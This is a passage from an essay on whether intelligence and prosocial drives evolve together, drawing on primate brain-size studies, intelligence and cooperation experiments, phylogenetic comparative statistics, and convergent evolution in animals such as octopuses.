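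The main analysis covered 128 species. Body size alone accounts for around 80% of the variation in brain size, and the best model, which added diet, mating system and group size, explained about a third of the rest. It scored 21.5 points better on the Akaike criterion than a model with body size alone. One of the largest increases in relative brain size occurred when species changed from a system in which a male's range overlaps those of several females to one in which several males and females live and mate together. Over the 73 million years of the evolutionary tree, such a change would make the brain about three times as large for a given body size. Within the multi-male system, switching to a diet of leaves would make it almost 50% smaller, although the standard error is nearly as large as the estimate itself.

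Mating system was the social variable that mattered, although the paper's title might suggest that Dunbar was half right. Group size had a slight effect, opposite to the one he predicted. Doubling it would shrink the brain by 2.7% over the same period, a result that probably comes from the lemurs and their relatives. The largest fall in brain size came with the change to polyandry, where one female mates with several males, in the marmoset family. Grabowski and colleagues warn that this estimate rests on few species. Even so, the Earth claim is hard to infer from these results, because the largest fall was in the family best known for helping.

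They also found that the causes differ between branches of the primates, and that diet and mating system explained 93% of the remaining variation among the monkeys of the Americas. *Why big brains?*, a 2021 comparison of primates and carnivores, also found that all the best models for primates included diet, and it found some evidence for sociality. In carnivores, the evidence pointed to ecology.

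### Recent studies

Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, replied to his critics by comparing pairs of related species from the older brain collection. Within pairs, the species with the larger brain for its body tended to live in larger groups (a correlation of 0.612) and to eat more fruit (0.415). He concludes that group life created the need for a large brain and that fruit helped to supply the energy for it. He also sorted the pairs into clusters and found that brain size followed time since divergence very closely within them, but he formed the clusters according to how far each pair lay from a fitted line, which makes a close fit within each cluster likely. The group-size correlation across all the pairs doesn't have this problem, but it depends on a small set of species that had already supported the hypothesis.

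Comparing populations of one species avoids many of the differences in ancestry and ecology that complicate comparisons between species. In *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025) compared two wild populations of a cichlid fish that occupy similar habitats but differ in how much shelter they have, and so in how socially they live. The more social population had larger brains. Because the study compared only two populations, some other difference between the sites could explain the result.

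Octopuses and their relatives show that large brains can evolve with very little social life. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, analysed 79 species, many of them solitary and at least 21 of them known to be cannibalistic. Species that live on or near the sea floor, where food is generally richer and more varied than in open water, had brains 0.58 standard deviations larger. Gregarious species had slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. Basava and colleagues also cite work in which solitary mole-rats and solitary reptiles have larger brains than social ones. According to *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, a big ant colony may need less from each worker's brain because the workers specialise, though the evidence is mixed.

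### Brain size as a measure of intelligence

All these studies use brain size to stand for intelligence, but they differ in how they measure it. An elephant's brain is much larger than a human's, and much of it controls a very large body. Many researchers therefore adjust for body size, but this can also mislead. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* gives the example of capuchin monkeys and gorillas, whose ranking by brain size relative to body size is the reverse of their ranking by cognitive ability.

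Among primates, absolute brain size seems to be more consistently linked to cognition and social life than relative brain size is. Shultz and Dunbar reviewed 44 published analyses and found that absolute brain size was linked to cognitive performance, innovation and similar behaviour in eight of nine cases, compared with three of nine for relative brain size. Sociality was linked to absolute brain size in three of four cases and to relative brain size in seven of fifteen. Shultz and Dunbar argue that adjusting for body size shifts the analysis from which animals can process the most information to which can meet the energy needs of an unusually large brain for their size, so it is not surprising that diet predicts relative brain size well.

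This is a reasonable defence of the social brain hypothesis, and it makes the fruit result less relevant to the Earth claim. But it isn't conclusive, because absolute brain size tends to increase with body size, and larger primates may differ from smaller ones in predators, lifespan and much else. Researchers have also given standard cognitive tests to fewer than two dozen primate species, so there is little direct evidence to check the proxy against. And absolute size is a poor proxy when comparing distantly related groups, since crows and parrots have small but neuron-rich brains and perform about as well as many primates.

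### Clever people and kind people

Studies of humans don't have to rely on proxies such as brain size, because psychologists can test people's intelligence directly and ask or observe how they treat others. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim et al., 2022) combined 272 samples with more than 160,000 people. Of the five broad personality traits that psychologists usually measure, openness to new experience was most closely linked to intelligence, with a correlation of 0.20, followed by neuroticism at −0.09. Agreeableness, which includes compassion, had a weaker link than either, so intelligence accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how agreeable people are. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle et al., 2013) found almost no relationship between intelligence and narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy.

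Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) followed about 700,000 Swedish men who had taken an intelligence test when called up for military service at around 18. In this study, by contrast, men with lower scores were more likely to have a conviction for violence, with a standardised association of −0.19. However, convictions are a poor measure of motive, because a clever man may be better at avoiding arrest, or may have a good job and more to lose from a conviction.

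### Intelligence in repeated games

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) gave laboratory participants a test of abstract reasoning and then divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them why. Members of each group played a prisoner's dilemma with one another. Two players who both cooperated earned 48 units each, and two who both defected earned 25 each. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12.

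In a single round, defecting always earns more than cooperating. But after each round there was a 75% chance of playing another with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect and then never cooperates again. If you always cooperate, you earn 48 units a round, or 192 in an average game. If you always defect, you earn 50 in the first round and 25 in each later one, or 125 in an average game.

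The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups began with similar rates of cooperation. As people played more games with new partners, cooperation became almost universal in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. Small differences in how people responded to a partner's last move built up over time. When Proto and colleagues instead sorted people by agreeableness or conscientiousness, those traits affected cooperation only temporarily. An earlier review by the economist Garett Jones (2008) found that in repeated prisoner's dilemmas at American universities, students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average entrance-test score.

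Foresight explains the high scorers' greater cooperation better than kindness does. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50%, the difference in cooperation between the groups disappeared. Cooperating with a partner who punished defection still earned more than defecting (96 units against 75 over an average game of two rounds), but the advantage was much smaller than in the longer games. If the high scorers had cooperated because they cared more about their partners, they should have cooperated more in the shorter games too.

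### What one species can show

Even a strong link between intelligence and kindness among humans would be weak evidence about minds in general. Nearly everyone in these studies inherited much the same emotional capacities, including attachment to parents and children, guilt, and distress at another person's pain. Comparing more and less intelligent people therefore can't show whether an intelligent mind without those capacities would be kind. The range of intelligence in these studies is also narrow compared with the difference between a human and a lemur.

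People with strongly psychopathic traits feel little guilt or concern for others, which makes them the closest human example of intelligence without evolved social emotions. If intelligence produced concern for others by itself, more intelligent people should tend to be less psychopathic. The correlation between intelligence and psychopathy is near zero, which suggests that intelligence doesn't have this effect within the human range, though most people in such studies have fairly ordinary levels of both.

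The results of the repeated games may also apply to minds that did not evolve. A player needs no sympathy to see that 192 is more than 125 and to stick to a plan that earns it. A mind with none of our emotions could do both if it expected to meet the same partners again and wanted what they could offer. So the human evidence gives some support to a link between intelligence and sustained cooperation in minds generally, but Armstrong expected a clever agent to drop this kind of cooperation once it stopped being useful.

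### Cause and effect

If brain size and group size do rise together in primates, the coupling claim also depends on which caused which. On Dunbar's account, predation selected for living in groups, which in turn selected for larger brains, so social life produced intelligence. A mind that became intelligent in some other way, as an octopus did, would have no particular reason to be sociable. The coupling claim would be stronger if intelligence led animals to value company, but the same correlation could arise in either case, or if a rich diet made both larger brains and larger groups possible.

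Dunbar (2026) tries to establish the direction of causation by comparing the six possible causal chains linking group size, brain size and body size. Only the chain from group size to brain size to body size was statistically significant. But a method that considers three variables can't exclude a fourth that affects two of them. Cauchoix and Chaine (2016), in *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, add that comparisons between living species use present conditions as a proxy for past ones, which may have been quite different. Powell and colleagues doubt that correlations with brain size can reveal why intelligence evolved, because the correlations change so easily with the data.

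Breeding experiments can do better than correlations because the experimenter chooses which animals reproduce. Cauchoix and Chaine describe one in which researchers selected guppies for large or small brains. After two generations, relative brain size differed by 9% between the two groups, and the large-brained females did better on a test of learning about numbers. A similar experiment could show whether a larger brain also changes how fish treat one another.

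In humans, comparing brothers removes some alternative explanations. When Frisell and colleagues compared full brothers, the association between intelligence and violent crime among Swedish men fell from −0.19 to −0.10, which suggests that much of it came from the families the men grew up in. Proto and colleagues took care to make their groups similar in other ways but could not assign intelligence at random. People who score well on reasoning tests may also be more patient, and patience alone would lead them to value the later rounds of a game more.

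## How shared ancestry shrinks the sample

Several of the studies of brain size and social life corrected for shared ancestry before reporting a correlation, because related species are not independent data points. Biologists call this problem phylogenetic non-independence. Marmosets and tamarins, for instance, both raise infants cooperatively, most likely because their common ancestor did. How much evidence remains after the correction depends on what is being estimated, and the usual corrections fail in a case that is very important to the coupling claim.

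### Felsenstein's worst case

In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985), the biologist Joseph Felsenstein illustrated the problem with an imaginary group of 40 species. One ancestor splits into two lineages, and much later each lineage produces 20 species in a short time. Two traits, say brain size and tail length, evolve at random and have no effect on each other. By chance, one of the two early lineages ends up with both a larger brain and a longer tail, and all 20 of its descendants inherit the combination.

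On a graph, the 40 species form two clusters, one low on both traits and the other high on both. An ordinary regression through all the points finds a statistically significant slope (p < 0.05), although there is no relationship within either cluster. The slope comes entirely from the difference between the clusters, which can't show that the traits are linked because a straight line passes through any two points. Felsenstein put the number of independent points in such data at "more nearly 3 than 40".

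Using a rank correlation, which makes fewer assumptions about the data, doesn't solve the problem, since it also came close to significance (p < 0.065). Choosing species at random doesn't help either. Felsenstein imagined two species that each give rise to 100 almost identical ones. Someone who draws 50 at random from the 200 is still, in effect, sampling two species, and will probably find a "significant" correlation between any two traits in which the original pair differed. Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019) credit his paper with forcing biologists to think about family trees whenever they test whether traits evolve together.

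### A model of drifting traits

Correcting for ancestry requires knowing how similar relatives should be. Felsenstein used Brownian motion, the model physicists use for the random movement of a particle in a fluid. In each short interval, a trait moves up or down by a random amount, independent of its earlier changes. After a time t, the total change follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a variance of σ²t, where σ² is the trait's rate of evolution. When a lineage splits, both branches start from the same value and then change independently.

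Two species therefore resemble each other to the extent that they wandered together. Their covariance is σ² multiplied by the length of time for which they had the same ancestors. Suppose that species A and B shared 9 million years of a 10-million-year history, that C and D did the same, and that the two pairs separated at the very beginning. In multiples of σ², the covariance matrix is:

| | A | B | C | D |
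|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

The correlation between A and B is 0.9, while we learn nothing about C from A beyond what we knew about their common ancestor. Ané (2008) points out in *Analysis of Comparative Data with Hierarchical Autocorrelation* that some other processes, including natural selection in an environment that changes at random, produce a matrix of the same form, so the model does not require evolution to be aimless.

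Felsenstein allowed one exception, for traits that adapt almost immediately to present conditions. Ancestry leaves no trace in such traits, so each species can count separately. Primate brain size seems to adapt far too slowly to qualify, based on estimates by Grabowski and colleagues. Helpfulness may be more flexible, since it varied widely between groups of Japanese macaques. But differences that appear so easily within a species are also a poor guide to what the species inherited.

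### Effective sample size

The effective sample size puts a number on the information lost to shared ancestry. Take 40 species in four unrelated groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.9 between members of the same group. For estimating the average of a trait, with n species in equal groups of m and a correlation of ρ within groups, the formula is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 40 / (1 + 9 × 0.9) ≈ 4.4.

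Measuring all 40 species estimates the average about as precisely as measuring four or five unrelated ones. If ρ, the correlation between species in the same group, were 0, the effective sample size would be 40. If ρ were 1, it would be 4, one for each group. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (Bartoszek, 2015) generalizes this calculation to real trees, which are less regular, by inverting the matrix of correlations between every pair of species and summing the entries of the inverse.

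Ané calculated the effective sample size for two real evolutionary trees. One contained 25 plant species whose flowers biologists had measured to estimate the size of their common ancestor's flower. Its effective sample size was 5.54, which makes the margin of error more than twice as wide as it would be with 25 independent species. The other tree contained 49 mammal species and had an effective sample size of 6.11.

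She also proved that the effective sample size for the ancestor's trait can never exceed kT/t, where k is the number of branches that leave the root of the tree, t is the length of the shortest of them, and T is the distance from the root to the living species. In the example of the four groups, each branch lasts for nine-tenths of the tree's history before it divides, so the limit is 4 × 10/9, or about 4.44. Increasing the sample from 40 species to 400 in the same groups would raise the effective size only from 4.40 to 4.44. Adding one species from a fifth unrelated branch would raise it by 1.

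Adding more species eventually stops improving our estimate of the root because they all descend from the same four early lineages. Studying more descendants only gives us a better idea of what those lineages were like just before they began to divide. Even if we could observe the lineages directly at that point, we would still be uncertain about the root, because each had already changed since diverging from it.

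In both of Ané's trees, 15 species gave nearly the maximum effective sample size if they represented as many of the early branches as possible. A researcher estimating how helpful mammals are on average would therefore learn more by testing elephants than by testing another macaque species.

### Averages and slopes

The effective sample size depends on the question, so it goes too far to conclude, as people sometimes do, that the whole animal kingdom is a single data point because all animals share an ancestor. The figures above concern averages and ancestral states. Bartoszek proposes another measure, based on how much of each species' value cannot be predicted from the others, which gives about 5.3 for the four groups of ten. For the relationship between two traits, shared ancestry may reduce the effective sample size only slightly.

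If one of two sister species has a slightly larger brain, we can check whether it is also the more helpful one, even if we don't know how large their ancestor's brain was or how helpful that ancestor was. Another pair of sister species elsewhere on the evolutionary tree provides a separate test, because whatever happened after the first pair split had no effect on the second pair.

Felsenstein turned this into a method called independent contrasts. It runs as follows:

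1. Take two species that are each other's closest relatives in the sample and subtract one's value from the other's, for both traits.
2. Divide each difference by its expected size, so that an old pair, which has had longer to diverge, doesn't count for more than a recent one. A and B above have evolved separately for 1 million years each, so the difference between them has a variance of 2σ², and one divides by the square root of that.
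3. Replace the pair with an estimate of their ancestor, and lengthen the branch below it slightly because the estimate is uncertain.
4. Repeat until only the root is left.

With 40 species, this produces 39 contrasts for each trait. If the Brownian model is right, each trait's contrasts are independent, and an ordinary test of whether the two sets are correlated is valid. For large samples, Ané proved that when both traits evolve by Brownian motion on the tree, the uncertainty about the slope between them shrinks as species are added, just as it would if the species were unrelated.

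The first premise of the argument from evolved minds, that the known intelligent species have prosocial drives, is a claim about an average, and that average may depend mostly on a handful of early lineages. The Earth claim is that more intelligent species tend to have stronger prosocial drives. This is a claim about a slope, and a hundred related species could test it quite well under the Brownian model.

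### A single large event

The Brownian model assumes that a trait changes in many small steps, at a steady rate. Felsenstein himself doubted this, noting that selection can push in the same direction for a long time, or push several lineages the same way at once because they share a climate or predators. An unreplicated event, a change that happened once in a group's history and passed to all its descendants, could do more damage to tests of a slope.

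Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, tested this by simulation. They let two unrelated traits evolve by Brownian motion on a tree with two large groups, like Felsenstein's, then added a single sudden jump in both traits on the branch leading to one group. The sizes of the two jumps were also unrelated. A sound test with a 5% threshold should find a false link in about 5% of such simulations. Independent contrasts found one far more often, and the proportion rose steeply with the size of the jumps. The same was true of phylogenetic regression, the more flexible method that has largely replaced contrasts and is equivalent to them under the Brownian model.

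A made-up example shows why. Suppose that 38 of the 39 contrasts show no relationship and have a typical size of 1 in each trait, while the last, from the branch with the jump, is 10 in one trait and 6 in the other. The regression line must pass through the origin, and the distant point pulls its slope to about 0.43, with a p-value well below 0.001. Without that point, the expected slope is zero. The method correctly allows for the relatedness of the 40 species, but it treats one strange event as strong evidence because it assumes Brownian motion, under which so large a change should not happen.

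Uyeda and colleagues found a milder case in real data. Scales and colleagues had compared the muscles of 22 lizard species and concluded that the proportion of fast-contracting fibres depends on how a lizard escapes predators. That explanation scored 13 points better than the next best on a version of the Akaike criterion. But four of the 22 species were horned lizards, which are peculiar in many ways. When Uyeda and colleagues allowed for one unexplained change in the ancestor of the horned lizards, that change received the most weight. Escape behaviour still explained a fair amount of the remaining variation, so the original conclusion still had support, but less than it had seemed to have.

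### Milk, hair and ear bones

The problem is starker when traits are either present or absent. All mammals produce milk and have bones in the middle ear that other animals lack, and each trait appeared once, on the branch leading to mammals. Nobody thinks this shows a connection between milk and hearing. In a 2015 paper, the biologists Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn called this pattern "Darwin's scenario", since Darwin had warned against inferring much from such cases. They showed that the standard test for such traits, devised by Mark Pagel, nearly always finds strong evidence of a link when traits follow this pattern.

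They found the same with what they called an unreplicated burst, where one trait appears once and the group that has it then repeatedly gains and loses another. The ear bones evolved once, for example, but mammals have gained and lost external testes several times. Those later changes look like many observations, but they all occurred within the one group in which the ear bones evolved.

In *Evolutionary Sample Size and Consilience in Phylogenetic Comparative Analysis*, Gardner and Organ (2021) argue that we cannot say hair and mammary glands evolved in a correlated way, because each evolved only once. Yet Pagel's test supports correlated evolution. Other methods, which assume a continuous quantity underlying each trait, were less prone to this error but still produced it when there were few independent changes.

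Uyeda and colleagues worked out why the test behaves like this. Let t be the length of the branch where both traits appeared and T the total length of all the branches in the tree. If each trait arises once and at random, the probability that it does so on that branch is t/T. If the traits are independent, both have to land there, which has a probability of (t/T)². If they always change together, only one event has to land there, with a probability of t/T. The likelihood ratio in favour of a link is therefore

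(t/T) / (t/T)² = T/t.

When the branch makes up a hundredth of the tree, the ratio is 100. If adding species makes the tree ten times as long, the ratio becomes 1,000, so the evidence for a link appears to grow tenfold even though neither trait has changed again.

This is more reasonable than it looks. If someone had picked two traits without knowing which animals had them, it would be a remarkable coincidence if both had arisen on the same short branch and no descendant had ever lost either. Uyeda and colleagues quote the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge, who insisted that "stasis is data". But biologists rarely choose traits blindly. They know before they test anything that milk and ear bones define mammals, which removes most of the surprise.

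Intelligence and concern for strangers, the traits in the coupling claim, have a similar history. They interest people partly because both are so striking in humans. After the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees, our ancestors also began to walk upright, lost most of their body hair and learned to cook. If that lineage were the only evidence, we would have no more reason to link intelligence to concern for strangers than to hairlessness.

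### Repairing the tests

Boyko and Beaulieu (2022), in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, think the fault lies in an unfair comparison. Pagel's test compares a model in which the traits affect each other with one in which they are independent. The independent model also assumes that each trait changes at the same rate everywhere on the tree, which poorly describes Darwin's scenario, where both traits appear quickly in one place and stay unchanged everywhere else. The linked model lets rates vary, so it can fit the data better for that reason alone.

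Boyko and Beaulieu solve this by letting rates vary in the independent model too. They add a hidden factor that can speed up or slow down change in both traits in part of the tree. In the mammal example, this factor is something like being a mammal. To test this, they simulated trees of 100 species, each with a group of 40 to 60 species in which both traits had appeared together. Pagel's test never favored independence. They then added a few exceptions, species with one trait but not the other, and compared the linked model with each version of independence. The table shows how many times better supported the linked model was. Boyko and Beaulieu regard anything above 2.7 as substantial support.

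| Where the exceptions are | Compared with ordinary independence | Compared with independence and a hidden factor |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the group (2 species) | 59.5 | 2.4 |
| Inside the group (2 species) | 78.2 | 3.2 |
| Both (4 species) | 11.4 | 0.2 |

Four exceptions among 100 species were enough to change which model did better. With no exceptions, the hidden-factor model did worse than the linked one, though a simplified version that Boyko and Beaulieu built for this case did better. They concede that such data contain no evidence of whether either trait evolved because of the other, so no statistical method can determine this from the data.

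For traits that vary by degree, such as brain size, Wang, Edge and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and mitigating confounding by unreplicated evolutionary events in phylogenetic regression*, borrow a remedy from human genetics. A study that pooled Finns and Italians would find that any gene variant more common in Finland is associated with owning a sauna. Geneticists correct for such spurious associations by identifying the main axes along which ancestry varies in the sample and including each person's position on them in the regression. Schraiber, Edge and Pennell (2024), in *Unifying approaches from statistical genetics and phylogenetics for mapping phenotypes*, showed that one general model covers both fields, so the same correction makes sense for species.

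Wang and colleagues add the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix to the phylogenetic regression as extra predictors. These eigenvectors are the patterns that account for most of the expected resemblance among the species. In Felsenstein's worst case, one of them assigns +1 to every species in one group and −1 to every species in the other. Including it absorbs the whole difference between the groups, so the slope is estimated only from variation within them. When Wang and colleagues applied the method to gene activity in cichlid fishes, it probably reduced the number of false links.

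This correction does not help in every case, and Wang and colleagues use mathematics and simulations to work out when it does. It must also have a drawback. If intelligence did produce prosocial drives, but mainly in a few big jumps at the base of large groups, the correction would discard much of the evidence along with the coincidences.

### Counting changes

Both repairs favour evidence from changes that have happened repeatedly. Bartoszek, following earlier work by Emília Martins and Thomas Hansen, states that for traits that are either present or absent, the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of independent evolutionary changes, however many species one observes. For the coupling claim, this means counting how many times intelligence rose separately and in how many of those cases prosocial drives also rose.

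Suppose prosocial drives rise in 80% of the lineages where intelligence does if the coupling claim is true, and in 50% if it is false. Each lineage where both rose then multiplies the odds on the claim by a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Five separate lineages would multiply the odds by about 10, but five species, or even 500, that inherited both traits from one ancestor would multiply them by only 1.6 in total. A lineage that became intelligent without becoming more prosocial would multiply the odds by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, which nearly cancels two lineages where both rose.

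By this standard, some of the earlier evidence is weaker than it looked. Much of the primate evidence that shared care explains helping better than brain size does may come from a single change in the common ancestor of marmosets and tamarins, and the human line adds one more. The corvid study probably adds two, because the carrion crow's close relatives in the sample mostly breed without helpers and the azure-winged magpie belongs to a different branch of the family. The eclectus parrot adds another. Five changes in the same direction would be respectable evidence that shared care promotes helping, although the crow and parrot results were fragile for other reasons.

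Shared ancestry also reduces the evidence against the claim that intelligence and sociability are coupled. Marmosets and tamarins are generous despite their small brains, but they are close relatives, so they count as one exception, not several. Exceptions are still valuable, as Boyko and Beaulieu's simulations show, particularly when they come from different parts of the evolutionary tree. An intelligent but solitary octopus and a helpful marmoset weaken the claim more than another dozen sociable monkeys would strengthen it.

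Gardner and Organ recommend designing studies around independent changes from the start and checking the results against other kinds of evidence, such as how the traits develop in a growing animal. Such evidence could help when two traits have arisen together only once, and the evolutionary tree therefore can't show whether they are linked. For example, if the same brain circuits turned out to support both planning and concern for others, that would be a reason to link the two.

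Felsenstein passed on a simpler design from an unidentified student. A researcher picks pairs of close relatives from all over the tree, such as two seals, two whales, two bats and two deer. The researcher then checks whether the species in each pair that is higher on one trait is also higher on the other. The pairs are independent, even if biologists are unsure how seals are related to bats. If the cleverer species were also the more prosocial in 15 pairs out of 20, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.04, two-sided).

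Such a study could test the Earth claim fairly, but two seals differ only slightly in intelligence, and the coupling claim is mostly of interest for minds at least as intelligent as ours. Felsenstein warned that the slope between two traits often changes with the level of comparison, so that close relatives show one relationship and distant groups another. Small differences in intelligence have evolved many times, which makes their effects easier to measure, but a change as large as the one in the human line may have happened only once. No number of pairs can show how much the slope would vary between biospheres, because every pair comes from the same one.

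## Separate origins of intelligence as natural experiments

Intelligence may have evolved several times on Earth, even though all life here shares a single history. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived roughly 550 million years ago and was probably a small, worm-like animal with a simple nervous system, so the intelligence an octopus uses to open jars must have evolved after the two lineages separated. This is an example of convergent evolution, in which similar traits evolve separately in lineages whose common ancestor lacked them. If crows, dolphins and elephants also became intelligent independently, each adds another case to the sample. Such cases are the best reply to the objection that all our evidence comes from one planet.

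### Replaying the tape of life

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould was sceptical that evolution would repeat its more interesting results. In *Wonderful Life*, he asked what would happen if someone rewound the tape of life and played it again. His main example was the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, when most major animal groups appeared alongside many strange creatures that later died out. Gould thought no biologist watching at the time could have guessed which would survive. Different survivors would have led to different animals, and he doubted that humans would appear again in a thousand replays.

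*Convergent evolution as natural experiment* (Powell and Mariscal, 2015) restates this as a claim about frequency. An outcome is *radically contingent* if it depends on events that would be missing from the vast majority of alternative histories. It could still be predictable. For example, an astronomer in the age of the dinosaurs might have seen the asteroid coming and worked out that mammals would benefit, but the mammals' success would still have depended on an accident.

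The outcome of replaying evolution also depends on how far back the replay starts. Powell (2020), in *Contingency and Convergence*, distinguishes shallow replays from deep ones. A replay from 10 million years ago, when apes already lived in trees, might easily produce another clever ape, while one from the Cambrian might not even produce animals with backbones.

Nobody can run such a replay, but Gould's critics reply that evolution has repeated itself. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs all evolved much the same streamlined shape. Powell and Mariscal agree that such repeats can serve as natural experiments, but think the critics have often counted the wrong ones.

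### When a repeat counts as a separate trial

In a natural experiment, researchers compare cases that already differ in one respect and are otherwise similar, such as two neighbouring towns of which only one adds fluoride to its water. To test Gould's claim, they need lineages that reached the same result from different starting points, not just lineages that live in different places.

On one Caribbean island after another, *Anolis* lizards have evolved the same set of body types, each suited to a particular part of the habitat. Several biologists and philosophers took this as evidence against Gould's view that evolution would turn out differently if it were replayed. But the lizards all began with very similar genes and ways of developing, so perhaps an *Anolis* lizard can change in only a few directions. A different ancestor might have produced none of those body types.

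Powell and Mariscal use the term *Gouldian repetition* for cases where a trait evolves again because natural selection acts on inherited machinery that could easily have been different. They call all other repeats *true convergence*. Gouldian repetition shows what the shared machinery tends to produce, so true convergence is better evidence about the trait in general.

They judge each repeat on three features:

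- **Independence** is how little the repeat owes to shared machinery. Distance on the evolutionary tree is a rough guide, though very distant animals can use the same old genes. A gene called *Pax-6* helps to start the growth of eyes in both insects and vertebrates. Powell and Mariscal still regard complex eyes as convergent, because the gene does not determine how the eye is built.
- **Specificity** is how much detail recurs. Blubber is more specific than insulation. Gould would happily have agreed that fast swimmers on any planet would be streamlined, since a squid is streamlined too and otherwise looks very little like a shark.
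- **Scope** is how common the necessary conditions are. Flowers adapted to pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, but only where there are beetles. Vessels for carrying water have evolved far less often, yet the physics behind them is the same everywhere.

The number of repeats therefore means little by itself. Image-forming eyes do well on all three features, because they evolved in very different animals and light behaves the same way on every planet. Powell and Mariscal count them among the strongest evidence against Gould, though they do not think the evidence is decisive.

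Their test is too lenient for the coupling claim. The strong form of Gould's thesis is that important and fairly specific outcomes would hardly ever recur, so a few true convergences count heavily against it. Most lineages with simple eyespots have never evolved an eye with a lens, but this doesn't support his thesis. The coupling claim is about a tendency, so the failures matter as much as the successes. If intelligence had arisen ten times with prosocial drives and ten times without, a list of only the ten prosocial species would be very misleading.

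### The candidates

The table lists the animals people most often mention as separate origins of intelligence. The dates are approximate, and the signs of intelligence come from very different tests and observations, so they cannot be used to rank the animals on one scale.

| Lineage | Last common ancestor with humans (million years ago) | Signs of intelligence | Social ecology | Prosocial behaviour |
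|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apes | 7 (chimpanzees), 15 (orangutans) | Make tools, judge what others can see | Chimpanzees live in groups, adult orangutans mostly alone | Chimpanzees hand over objects that others can't reach, but give little food in tests |
| Cetaceans (whales and dolphins) | 90 | Imitate others, and some dolphins use sponges as tools | Many dolphins form lasting bonds and alliances | Dolphins hold injured companions up to breathe |
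| Elephants | 100 | Use branches as tools, wait for a partner when a task needs two | Families of females that share the care of calves | Assist calves and approach companions in distress |
| Corvids | 320 | Make tools, remember where they hid food | Lasting pairs, with helpers or colonies in some species | From 0% to 98% of food delivered in group tests |
| Parrots | 320 | Learn words for objects, solve mechanical puzzles | Lasting pairs, often in flocks | From 25% to 98% of food delivered in group tests |
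| Octopuses | 550 | Use tools, solve problems, play | Mostly solitary | Females guard their eggs, but help for other adults is unknown or very rare |
| Ants and bees | 550 | Bees learn "same" and "different" | Many species live in colonies with shared care of young | Extreme cooperation, with unknown motives |

The seven rows represent fewer than seven independent trials. Humans and chimpanzees probably inherited much of their intelligence from the same ancestor. Parrots are the closest living relatives of the order of birds that includes corvids, so parrots and corvids may also have inherited some of their intelligence from a common ancestor.

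The deepest separations are between vertebrates, cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and arthropods, the group that includes insects. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Rachell Powell, first author of the 2015 paper (a different Powell compared the datasets on primate brains), argued that brains, active bodies and good vision evolved together in all three groups. She also thinks that each group separately evolved a unified picture of the world, in which objects have places and properties. This is good evidence that minds of some kind evolve repeatedly, but they may be very far from being able to build a radio telescope.

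Intelligence must have evolved at least once for anyone to be asking about it, but it didn't have to evolve a second time. Powell therefore thinks that separate origins of intelligence partly avoid the bias that comes from being an observer, an idea Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have also used.

Five of the seven rows cover vertebrates, and this matters more for prosocial drives than for intelligence. Mammal mothers were feeding and protecting their young long before the ancestors of apes, whales and elephants separated, so each of these lineages could already care about another animal when it became highly intelligent. Most birds also look after their eggs or chicks. Intelligence may therefore be truly convergent in elephants and dolphins, while their kindness may be a Gouldian repetition that depends on maternal care inherited from early mammals.

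An elephant that comes to a frightened companion may be extending to adults a concern that its ancestors felt only for calves. Intelligence might have helped with that extension, and if it did, that would be evidence for the coupling claim. But we can't learn from elephants what would happen in a clever animal with no such concern to extend. Octopuses and insects are much more useful for that question.

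### Octopuses

Octopuses are recognisably intelligent. According to Basava and colleagues, they use tools, navigate, solve problems and sometimes play. Most live briefly and die after breeding once. Females of many species guard their eggs, but the parents don't raise the young. The usual explanations for octopus intelligence involve predators, competition with fish and the difficulty of finding hidden prey, none of which requires social life. Basava and colleagues also found no link between large brains and social life in cephalopods.

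Recent observations suggest that "solitary" is too strong a word for octopuses. The University of Sydney's *Octopuses shed their asocial reputation* (2016) describes what researchers saw in more than 52 hours of footage from a crowded site in Jervis Bay, Australia. The octopuses pushed one another around, threw others out of the site and sometimes fought hard. UIC Today's *New evidence suggests that octopuses aren’t loners* reports a second settlement in the area, where up to 15 octopuses chased one another, changed colour and evicted neighbours from their dens.

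The octopuses in Jervis Bay also throw silt, shells and algae, gathering the material in their arms and propelling it with a jet of water. *In the line of fire* (Godfrey-Smith, Scheel and colleagues, 2022) reports that this material often hit other octopuses when the thrower was interacting with them. Throws in these encounters were more vigorous than others and more often used silt, and some seem to have been aimed.

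Other octopuses are more peaceful. Edsinger (2020) describes laboratory groups whose members tolerated one another as long as they were well fed and similar in size, although a dominant animal might take the best den. National Geographic (2014) reports that the Pacific striped octopus lives in groups of up to 40. An octopus's social behaviour may depend a good deal on its species and on how crowded it is, but none of these reports describes one octopus helping another.

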